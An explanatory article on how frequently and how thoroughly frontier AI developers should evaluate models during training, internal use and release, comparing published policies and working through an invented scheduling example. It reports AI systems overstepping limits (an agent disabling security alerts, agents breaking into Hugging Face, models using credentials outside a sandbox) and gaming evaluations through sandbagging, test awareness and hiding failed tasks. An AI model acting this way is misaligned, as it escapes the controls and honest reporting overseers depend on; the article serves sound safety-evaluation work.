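# How often and how thoroughly to run safety evaluations while developing a frontier AI model

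## Training stages, evaluations and failures that occur only sometimes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers run safety evaluations on these models to test for abilities that someone could misuse, such as breaking into computer systems, and for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as concealing a failed task from the user. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, publish many of their results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Deciding how often to test and how much work to put into each test is hard, mainly because the models keep changing and many of their failures occur only some of the time.

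### From pre-training to later updates

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model predicts the data better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) measures this effort as training compute, the total number of operations used in training. A single Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, which is about what a thousand of those processors would perform in a year at that speed.

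As compute grows, the model's predictions improve fairly steadily, and its general abilities tend to improve with them. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one separately. Chemistry questions and programming exercises are useful tests at this stage, but tests of conduct mostly aren't, because the raw model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to act as an assistant or to work through a task with tools.

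A raw count of operations does not reflect improvements in methods, so developers also use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half the operations to reach the same performance, a run that uses it with five times as many operations has ten times the effective compute of the old run. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure, so any figure for it is an estimate.

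Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model gets better at long tasks, but it may also learn ways of earning a score that its designers never intended. A developer who tracks only raw compute can largely miss this stage. Heim and Koessler write that fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The 1% figure is from 2024 and has probably risen, since reinforcement learning runs are now large themselves.

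Tests of conduct start to become useful at this stage. In a post on measuring alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), OpenAI describes tracking signs of misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly published model, and found that measured safety changed from one training stage to another. The branches of training differed in both data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the change.

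A model enters internal deployment when the developer's own staff and systems start to use it. Its parameters may not change, but it now works on real projects, with real credentials and access to the company's computers. Observing the model at work reveals behavior that a test designer might not think of. OpenAI describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts.

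Models can also cause harm before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the incident to OpenAI's later decision to let outside assessors examine its checkpoints. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly includes a review process before internal deployment.

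Release exposes the model to many more people and tasks, and to some users who want to misuse it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, signatories carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the market. Earlier in the model's life, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which are conditions set in advance, such as a date or an amount of compute. A release also includes a configuration as well as the model's parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations, one for general use and one with looser restrictions for vetted customers.

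Later updates may involve little training. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it gave one reason for testing more often as advances in reasoning, which let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* showed that the safety of Qwen3, another open model, can differ depending on whether the user turns extended reasoning on or off, even though the parameters stay the same.

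### What the evaluations measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, the model tries to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people have already published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic switched off the safeguards of Opus 5.5 for the comparison. With them on, a refusal would have hidden an ability that the model has. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training.

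An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do. Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without leaving it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this fall could come from the model recognising the test, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic concedes that this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

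A model that recognises a test may not always behave better in it. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking them even where its absolute rates were inaccurate.

Safeguard evaluations test the barriers around the model, such as trained refusals, access controls and the classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat these safeguards, in Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also checked how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Both measurements matter when a safeguard changes. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the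 protection is just as robust. The drop alone can't establish that the protection is as robust, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

### Frequency and granularity

The frequency of evaluations can be measured in weeks, compute or training stages. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute during training, a rule that *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes with approval.

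Granularity is how many checkpoints, versions, risk areas and task steps the developer looks at separately. Two developers who both test every fortnight can learn very different amounts if their granularity differs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and within biology it separates the evaluations for a "High" level of capability from those for a "Critical" one. It also covers two versions, Astra and Sol. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged Astra, but not Sol, to have reached the High level for AI self-improvement, so a single verdict on GPT-6.2 would have been wrong about one of them.

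Developers can more easily forget the individual steps of a task. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job, the developer can record one pass or fail for the whole job or examine each action. A single pass or fail won't show that the agent exceeded its permissions halfway through if the finished work is good.

### Deterministic and statistical failures

Deterministic failures occur every time the same conditions recur. If a developer forgets to connect a safety filter to one of the routes by which customers reach a model, every harmful request on that route goes unfiltered, and one test request is enough to expose the mistake. After the repair, one more test is enough to confirm that the filter works, and no further tests are needed until somebody changes the route, the filter or the model.

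A statistical failure occurs in some trials of a task and not in others, where a trial is one run of a model on that task. To estimate the rate of such failures, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses a standard method from reliability engineering. Each response to a given prompt, at given settings, is assumed to fail with an unknown probability *p*. If *k* of *n* responses fail, the estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*. Broadwater treats the responses as independent as an approximation, and warns that correlated responses would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

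A language model writes by computing a probability for every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely candidates a better chance of being drawn, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For each of the four models, between 18% and 28% of requests received different labels under different combinations.

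Setting the temperature to zero did not quite eliminate this variation, and 5% to 12% of requests still changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the processors and partly to errors by the judging model, so not all of it is real variation in the tested model. The tested models had 8 to 12 billion parameters or slightly fewer, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier models, although the random draw works the same way in both.

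Larsen also found that instability varied widely by topic, so an average over all the requests would hide large differences. Among 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label), while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

A model can also fail only sometimes because the context varies. Users word the same request differently and supply different files and tools. A model could fail every time under one rare combination of these, and the failure would still look like an occasional accident to a developer who samples ordinary use. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the range of situations, and it can change with the situations even if the model stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model into every possible environment.

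A failure rate that is tolerable for a single action can become intolerable over a long task. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each action, and that the actions are independent. A task of 10 actions then goes wrong about 1% of the time, and a task of 200 actions goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Real actions are not independent, since an early mistake affects what follows, but the risk still grows with the number of actions.

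A clean result from a few trials is therefore weak evidence. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on a shallow test, with three responses per prompt, could differ substantially in failure rate under heavier sampling. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that shallow testing "systematically underestimates" the risk. "Systematically" needs qualifying, because small samples estimate a fixed failure rate correctly on average. But when failures are rare, most small samples contain none, so a developer who draws only one sample will usually see no failures. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

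### An invented example

Later sections base their calculations on the following invented case. A developer trains a new model, using 10 times the effective compute of the last model it fully evaluated for pre-training alone. Pre-training takes 16 weeks at a steady pace. Reinforcement learning takes another 8 weeks, with a checkpoint every two days, 28 in all. The developer then uses the model internally for four weeks before releasing it. After release, customers run one million agent sessions a day.

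By about the eleventh day of pre-training, the model has used as much effective compute as its predecessor used in total. For the remaining 14-plus weeks of pre-training, it is beyond the scale of any model the developer has fully evaluated. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its *Risk Report* that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If the developer tests only the last of the 28 reinforcement learning checkpoints, an unwanted behavior that appears in the second week can go unnoticed for about six weeks while training builds on it. If the behavior occurs in one session out of 100,000, a test of a thousand sessions will almost certainly miss it, yet it will occur about ten times a day after release.

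Testing all five risk areas at each of the 28 checkpoints yields 140 results. If each test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, there will be about seven false alarms even if the model has not changed, and staff must investigate each of them. The tests also use computing power that could have gone into training, and expert judgement, which is even scarcer. Any evaluation that takes longer than two days is unfinished when the next checkpoint arrives, so the developer must either delay the run or continue without the result.

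## Deciding when an evaluation is due

Developers pick trigger points somewhere between testing every checkpoint and testing only the finished model. No single quantity can define every trigger point, because further training is not the only way a model can become more dangerous. It can also become more dangerous when it gets a better tool or a larger group of users, even if its parameters stay the same.

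### What each kind of trigger point misses

Compute is the easiest basis for scheduling evaluations because a developer knows roughly how much each week of a training run will use before the run begins, and can schedule tests and book experts in advance. But the same amount of compute can produce very different levels of ability. Hillebrandt (2023) notes in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* that the gains from better algorithms and data vary more than the gains from compute. Using effective compute corrects for this only as far as the developer can estimate it accurately.

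Some capability gains involve no training, so a rule based on compute would not trigger a test when they occur. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much better prompting technique, redo their forecasts, and find that the next model will probably reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months.

A calendar rule covers improvements that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic made six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation work a trigger for assessment, using calendar time because it had no metric for the work's effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of excerpts from twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reproduces the passage. The drawback of a calendar rule is that the interval doesn't change with the pace of development. An assessment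 is due even after six months of little progress, and a developer can produce two generations of model before the next one is due.

Testing at the end of a stage suits the way developers work, because the model has stopped changing and someone has to make a decision about it. The weakness is that the model goes untested during the stage, which in the invented case means up to eight weeks of reinforcement learning. Stages have also become less distinct as developers improve models through smaller and more frequent updates.

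Wider access is also a trigger, because giving a second department use of a model exposes it to new files, permissions and people even if its capabilities haven't changed. A rule that considered only users would have come too late for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Access rules therefore need to cover what a model can reach from its test environment as well as who can use it.

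New tools change what a model can do, even when the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several changes that can make an earlier report on a model inapplicable, including letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its parameters and adding significant features. Allowing a model more computation per answer can also make an earlier report inapplicable. The developer controls all of these changes and can test before making them, but it doesn't control the tools that customers build after release and may never hear of them.

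A jump on a general benchmark is a useful trigger because the score reflects improvements whatever their cause, whether better data, a new algorithm or a cleverer prompt. Magic, a company that builds coding models, used this kind of trigger. According to METR, it promised to write a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations into its policy once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. But Magic would check the score at the end of a training run, so the timing of the check still depended on the stage of development.

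Benchmark scores also have to rise with the hazardous ability. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model already found to be clearly below that threshold. This takes little effort and is sensible while that holds. It fails if a model is mediocre at the benchmark but good at the hazardous task, or if it performs below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A benchmark on which models already score near 100% can't show a jump in ability.

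All of these triggers fit capability evaluations better than alignment evaluations. A new scoring procedure in reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide failed tasks without changing any capability score or adding much compute. A change in what the training rewards, or in what the model may do without permission, is a more sensible trigger for alignment evaluations.

Most of these conditions take little effort to monitor, so a developer can use several and test when any one of them is met. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, does this. Its lighter-touch evaluations are due at each doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks, before new teams gain access, and before the model receives new tools or runs significant internal operations. METR does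 not present the draft as what it would recommend if there were no regulation to satisfy. The draft also gives no justification for these triggers, only a bracketed note telling the developer to add one.

### The rules that developers have published

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, reportedly called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The policy defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as extra compute, which helps explain why it would measure increases in effective compute. OpenAI's 2x rule, published in December 2023, was part of a broader promise to evaluate as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework reportedly called for an evaluation after every sixfold increase and every three months.

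These early rules called for an evaluation whenever training compute had grown by a set multiple, and added another trigger for whatever training compute doesn't capture. The later rules vary much more.

| Date | Policy | Compute | Calendar | Stage or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | 4x effective compute (reported) | Three months (reported) | |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, beta framework | Over 2x effective compute | Monthly internal report | Before, during and after training; major algorithmic breakthrough |
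| 2024 | Google DeepMind, first framework | 6x (reported) | Three months (reported) | |
| 2024 | Naver, quoted by METR | 6x performance, with compute as an indicator | Quarterly | |
| 2025 | Microsoft, quoted by METR | | At least every six months | During pre-training, after it, and before deployment |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | None | None | New or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold |
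| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2, quoted by METR | 4x effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | Discretion of the responsible officer |
| 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Chosen by the developer | Lighter-touch tests: chosen by the developer. Full assessment: at least every six months for its most capable models on the market | Full assessment at least before the model goes on the market |
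| 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0, quoted by METR | | | First external deployment; later versions with meaningful new capabilities |
| 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Timing now comes under Risk Reports | | |

Anthropic kept its compute multiple the longest. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. A model met that standard if its effective compute had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements had accumulated. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order it. Extending the calendar interval from three months to six gives staff more time for each assessment but lets models improve more between assessments.

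OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the 2x rule, which tied evaluations to training compute. Its change log lists twelve key changes, but not this one. The closest thing to an explanation is the framework's remark about reasoning advances that need less training. If that is right, a rule based on training compute would not trigger an evaluation for many of the changes that matter. OpenAI now tests every deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. This includes frontier models intended for release, agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable.

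An event rule of this kind can cover a prompting breakthrough or a new tool, which a rule based on a multiple of compute cannot. It also leaves more to the developer's discretion. An outsider with the compute figures could check whether OpenAI had tested at each doubling, but could hardly check OpenAI's judgment that an update had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

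The event rule also has a gap during training. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its Critical level, so a test just before deployment is too late. The framework therefore lets OpenAI select a checkpoint to test during development when its forecasts suggest a severe risk. This provision soon became relevant when OpenAI disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

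Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction. According to the passage METR quotes from version 3.0, the company assesses risk for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. To spot such increases, it runs automated benchmarks, for example when a pre-training or post-training run finishes. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" at the stages listed in the table and repeats it at least every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tooling. It looks more deeply at any model that shows frontier capabilities.

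The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose when to run lighter-touch evaluations. Under Measure 1.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, they describe and justify their trigger points. Measure 1.2 lets them define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation used when the model runs, or "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions the model has. The Code sets no multiple for compute growth, so a developer could use a 2x or a 10x rule, provided that it can defend the number. The evaluation results then determine whether the developer broadens the assessment or conducts a full one. After release, signatories repeat the full assessment at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. METR's draft framework lists exceptions, such as a model that has not changed since its last report.

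California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The law doesn't set how often the developer must test between summaries.

OpenAI (2026) stated in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the 2025 event rule still applied then. It also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. As of October 2026, the section on risk analysis states that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and gives no interval. The full framework has to contain the trigger points and their justification, but the public can't check them from that passage.

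Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has been in force since July 2026. It keeps the structure of version 3.0, which Anthropic called a "comprehensive rewrite" and built around published safety roadmaps and periodic Risk Reports on its deployed models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the heading "Scope and Timing" is now in the chapter on those reports. The 4x rule is therefore best cited as a feature of version 2.2, and Anthropic's current interval is in that chapter of the 2026 policy.

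*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, assessed the rewrite as a whole and concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to fixed intervals. An interval that a developer quietly ignores is worse than none, but a developer without one can postpone a test without breaking any promise.

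### The rules applied to the example

In the invented case, pre-training compute grows at a steady pace, passing 2x at week 3.2, 4x at week 6.4, 6x at week 9.6 and 8x at week 12.8, and reaching 10x at week 16. Reinforcement learning then runs until week 24 and internal use until week 28, when the model goes on sale. The table below starts every calendar rule at week 0 and assumes that reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to the compute count.

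| Rule used alone | Tests due, by week | Longest stretch without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2x effective compute | 3.2, 6.4, 12.8 | 15.2 weeks |
| Every 4x | 6.4 | 21.6 weeks |
| Every 6x | 9.6 | 18.4 weeks |
| Every three months | 13, 26 | 13 weeks |
| Every six months | 26 | 26 weeks |
| End of pre-training, end of reinforcement learning, before release | 16, 24, 28 | 16 weeks |
| Every 2x, after reinforcement learning, before release | 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 24, 28 | 11.2 weeks |

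Under a pure 4x rule, the second test is due at 16x, which the run never reaches. The last 60% of pre-training therefore passes without a test, and the developer will test at the end only if another rule requires it. The 6x rule leaves a shorter gap than the 4x rule because its single test falls later. A developer can avoid ending the run with an untested stretch by dividing the planned increase into equal ratios. For a 10x increase, three steps of about 2.15x put tests at weeks 3.4, 7.4 and 16.

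The three-month rule gives the shortest gap of any single rule, but its tests fall at weeks 13 and 26, before and after reinforcement learning. A developer following it would never test the model during the stage in which it learns to act. Even under the combined rule in the last row, the model isn't tested until those eight weeks are over. The easiest remedy is to add a lighter evaluation every week or two during that stage.

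Whether an evaluation is due here depends heavily on how the developer counts effective compute. If reinforcement learning were worth a factor of 5, the low end of the range that Heim and Koessler cite, the model's effective compute would go from 10x to 50x and trigger an evaluation under the 2x, 4x and 6x rules. A developer that counts only operations would record an increase of a few per cent and run no evaluation. Anthropic's admission that it had no metric for these gains suggests that most developers can't count them reliably, and that they should never rely on a compute rule alone after pre-training.

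### Setting an early-warning level

After a good test result, training can continue until the next result, and the model keeps improving during that time. The developer therefore has to act when a score is still somewhat below the capability threshold. Four quantities determine the size of this gap.

Let *T* be the score that marks the threshold and *g* the growth in score per week. The next test begins after an interval *I* and takes a time *E* to produce a result. The developer then needs a time *R* to respond, for instance by tightening security. If today's score is *c* and training never stops, the score will have reached *c* + *g*(*I* + *E* + *R*) by the time the response takes effect. That total stays below *T* only if today's score is below

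*T* − *g* × (*I* + *E* + *R*),

which is the early-warning level.

Suppose the threshold in the invented case is a score of 60% on a cybersecurity test, scores rise by 2 points a week during reinforcement learning, a test takes one week, and a response takes three. If the developer tests every eight weeks, the early-warning level is 60 − 2 × (8 + 1 + 3), or 36%. Testing every two weeks raises it to 48%. Testing every checkpoint, with checkpoints two days apart, raises it only to just over 51%, because testing and responding still take four weeks. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by preparing its safeguards in advance than by testing more often. It can also pause the run while it tests and responds, so that only the interval between tests counts, but its processors sit idle during the pause.

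Abilities that grow by a constant factor need the same calculation with ratios. A model's task horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose horizons double every four months, and testing and responding take one month. With three months between tests, the horizon can grow for four months and double, so a threshold of 40 hours needs an early-warning level of 20 hours. With six months between tests, it can grow for seven months, by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so the level falls to about 12 hours.

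If the early-warning level is low, the developer will start building safeguards for some models that would never have needed them. A high level works only if the growth estimate is right. If horizons double every three months instead of four, they grow fourfold in six months, and the 12-hour level is too high. The model's score is also likely to be too low. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a cautious developer would lower the level further to allow for that.

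The published policies describe the same aim in words. Anthropic wanted its models to be far enough below the thresholds that it could be confident in its existing safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI attached the same consequences to forecast "high" risk as to measured "high" risk, because hardening security takes time. Under Measure 1.1 of the EU Code, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and may give a range or a probability distribution. A developer that has made this estimate honestly has most of what it needs to work out *g*.

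### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The calculation assumes that growth is steady enough to estimate, but researchers disagree about how often it is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper Hillebrandt draws on, described tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a low score at one trigger point gives little assurance about the next, however generous the margin. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that its forecasts could fail in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly.

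Hillebrandt also cites the main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argues that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has ten independent steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. That rises to 3% at 70% per step, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. The model's per-step accuracy improves steadily, but a chart of solved problems stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

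Giving partial credit would have shown the improvement earlier, as would measuring the model's loss, which is how little probability it gives to the correct text. Hillebrandt reproduces charts comparing loss with error rate for LaMDA, a Google language model, and writes that loss improves early while ability on real tasks lags behind. Scores can also jump because a test is small. One task in the original paper had only 32 questions, so three more correct answers would raise the score by 9 points.

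The reply is convincing about many of the charts, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Capability thresholds usually describe whole tasks, and someone trying to break into a computer system gets no partial credit. The effect is stronger for long tasks. An agent that needs 200 consecutive successful actions finishes 13% of its tasks if each action succeeds 99% of the time, and 82% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. An outsider who saw only whether tasks were finished would reasonably call that a sudden leap. The developer can also record how often each action succeeds. Because that rate changes more slowly, the developer should use it to forecast the leap and set *g*.

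The way a test is scored doesn't explain every jump. A new tool or prompting method can raise a score from one day to the next, with no gradual rise beforehand. Hillebrandt adds that some abilities emerge late in training, and that a model that will end up better than its rivals may look worse early on. The LaMDA evidence is several years old and comes from short questions, so it can't establish how agents trained with reinforcement learning behave. The safest assumption when scheduling evaluations is that finer measurement would make many jumps foreseeable, but not all.

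The choice between 2x and 4x depends partly on whether ability rises steadily or can jump. If it rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, it rises twice as much over a fourfold interval, and the developer can compensate with a wider margin. The 4x rule then produces some false warnings but halves the number of tests. If ability can jump, no margin is wide enough, and the multiple limits how long a newly dangerous model can keep training before anyone notices. If the jump comes just after the 4x test in the invented case, testing under the 2x rule reveals it at week 12.8, while testing under the 4x rule alone doesn't reveal it before release.

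A developer can replace some of this argument with data by running the automated tests on closely spaced saved checkpoints of its previous model to see how much the scores moved per doubling. Smooth curves in every risk area would support a 4x rule with a margin, while a steep curve in any one area would justify 2x or less there. Past runs can't rule out a new kind of jump, particularly if the training method has changed, but they are better evidence than a number copied from another company's policy.

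### Testing more often as capability rises

Hillebrandt proposed testing more often as a training run progresses. He observed that developers in 2023 tested at steady intervals, or even less often as training went on. He suggested shortening the intervals exponentially after 10^22 operations, before the model approaches the performance of the last frontier model, and stopping the run automatically if the tests show a discontinuity. He also suggested that a developer with a new algorithm or dataset start with a small pilot, pausing at perhaps 10^19 operations to check whether the model is already surprisingly good for its size.

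The absolute numbers are outdated. Because 10^22 operations is a thousandth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, a frontier developer would reach its most frequent testing long before the model was capable enough to warrant it. Chance would also trigger the automatic stop, since a developer who runs many noisy tests will see some apparent jumps. Hillebrandt proposed a statistical correction for this.

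The principle holds up better, and the early-warning formula gives it a firmer basis than compute does. Solved for the interval, the formula becomes

*I* = (*T* − *c*)/*g* − *E* − *R*,

so the permissible wait shrinks as the score *c* approaches the threshold. Take the 40-hour threshold again, with horizons doubling every four months and one month for testing and responding. A model with a 5-hour horizon is three doublings away, or 12 months, and can wait 11 months for its next test. At 10 hours the wait is 7 months, at 20 hours it is 3 months, and at 30 hours it is about three weeks. Above roughly 34 hours the formula gives a negative number, which means that the developer should already be putting the safeguards in place. The long waits are only as good as the growth estimate, so a fixed maximum of a few months is a sensible backstop.

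Within a single run at a steady pace, a rule based on compute multiples lengthens the intervals between tests. In the invented example, the 2x tests come at weeks 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8. That spacing is defensible as long as ability follows the logarithm of compute, because the last 3.2 weeks of pre-training add only 25% to the total, whereas the 3.2 weeks after the first test doubled it. It stops being defensible when reinforcement learning begins and scores start to climb for reasons that are barely reflected in the compute count. The developer should expect its shortest intervals during reinforcement learning and should recalculate them after each result, since every new score changes both the distance to the threshold and the estimate of how fast the model is approaching it.

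## Deciding how thorough each evaluation should be

Testing every few days during reinforcement learning is practical only if most of the tests are quick, and quick tests miss things that longer ones find. A developer therefore has to decide how thorough to be at each trigger point and which quick-test results justify a longer follow-up. The durations below are rough estimates unless a source is named.

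### From question sets to human trials

An automated question set is the least thorough kind of evaluation. Thousands of questions can run in parallel, so a set takes minutes or hours and a developer can repeat it at every checkpoint. It measures what a model knows and whether its score has changed, but it can't measure whether the model could apply that knowledge over a long task. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that scores can also change with minor formatting choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice or open, or the order of the answer options.

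The grader is often another language model. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that, according to Anthropic, these graders can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a reply with harmful content because it includes a warning. Developers need to check a sample of the grader's scores against human experts before they trust a trend in the scores.

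In an automated agent task, the model gets a goal, some tools and a computing environment, and a program or another model checks what it did. A batch takes hours or days to run, but building realistic environments can take weeks. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an example that simulates a model working on safety research inside an AI company. Tasks like this can show whether a model manages to complete a long series of steps, and what it does along the way. The results are also harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents change the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because a tool broke, the time ran out or the model refused.

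Strong elicitation means spending days or weeks more on the same tasks to get the model's best performance. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code mentions more computation per answer, better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that manages its work), prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for the highest system settings and the best available scaffolds, and suggests fine-tuning if the company plans to release the model's parameters.

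Critics say that developers often fall short of this. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under-elicit their models and publish too little for outsiders to tell how badly. The post *new website analyzing ai companies model evals* applies the criticism to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025 whose cybersecurity tests seemed good but probably used poor elicitation. The results therefore did not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities.

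According to the same post, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved without much effort. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try at every task, and the tries are independent, it passes on average 10% of the tasks with one try each and about 65% with ten.

Anthropic has also reported under-elicitation in its own testing. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses a 2026 test of whether that model could choose well how often to take a harmful action. Anthropic was less confident in the result because it considered the model under-elicited, and it had no alternative test. thezvi would assume that future models have this ability, since a model could fail the test deliberately to hide it. OpenAI's framework has a similar fallback, which replaces the measured score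 with a conservative upper bound if elicitation can't overcome sandbagging.

A developer can look for some of these problems with little effort. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. thezvi objects that such a check relies on sandbagging showing up in the evaluated model's visible reasoning, and that it may stop showing up there when it matters most.

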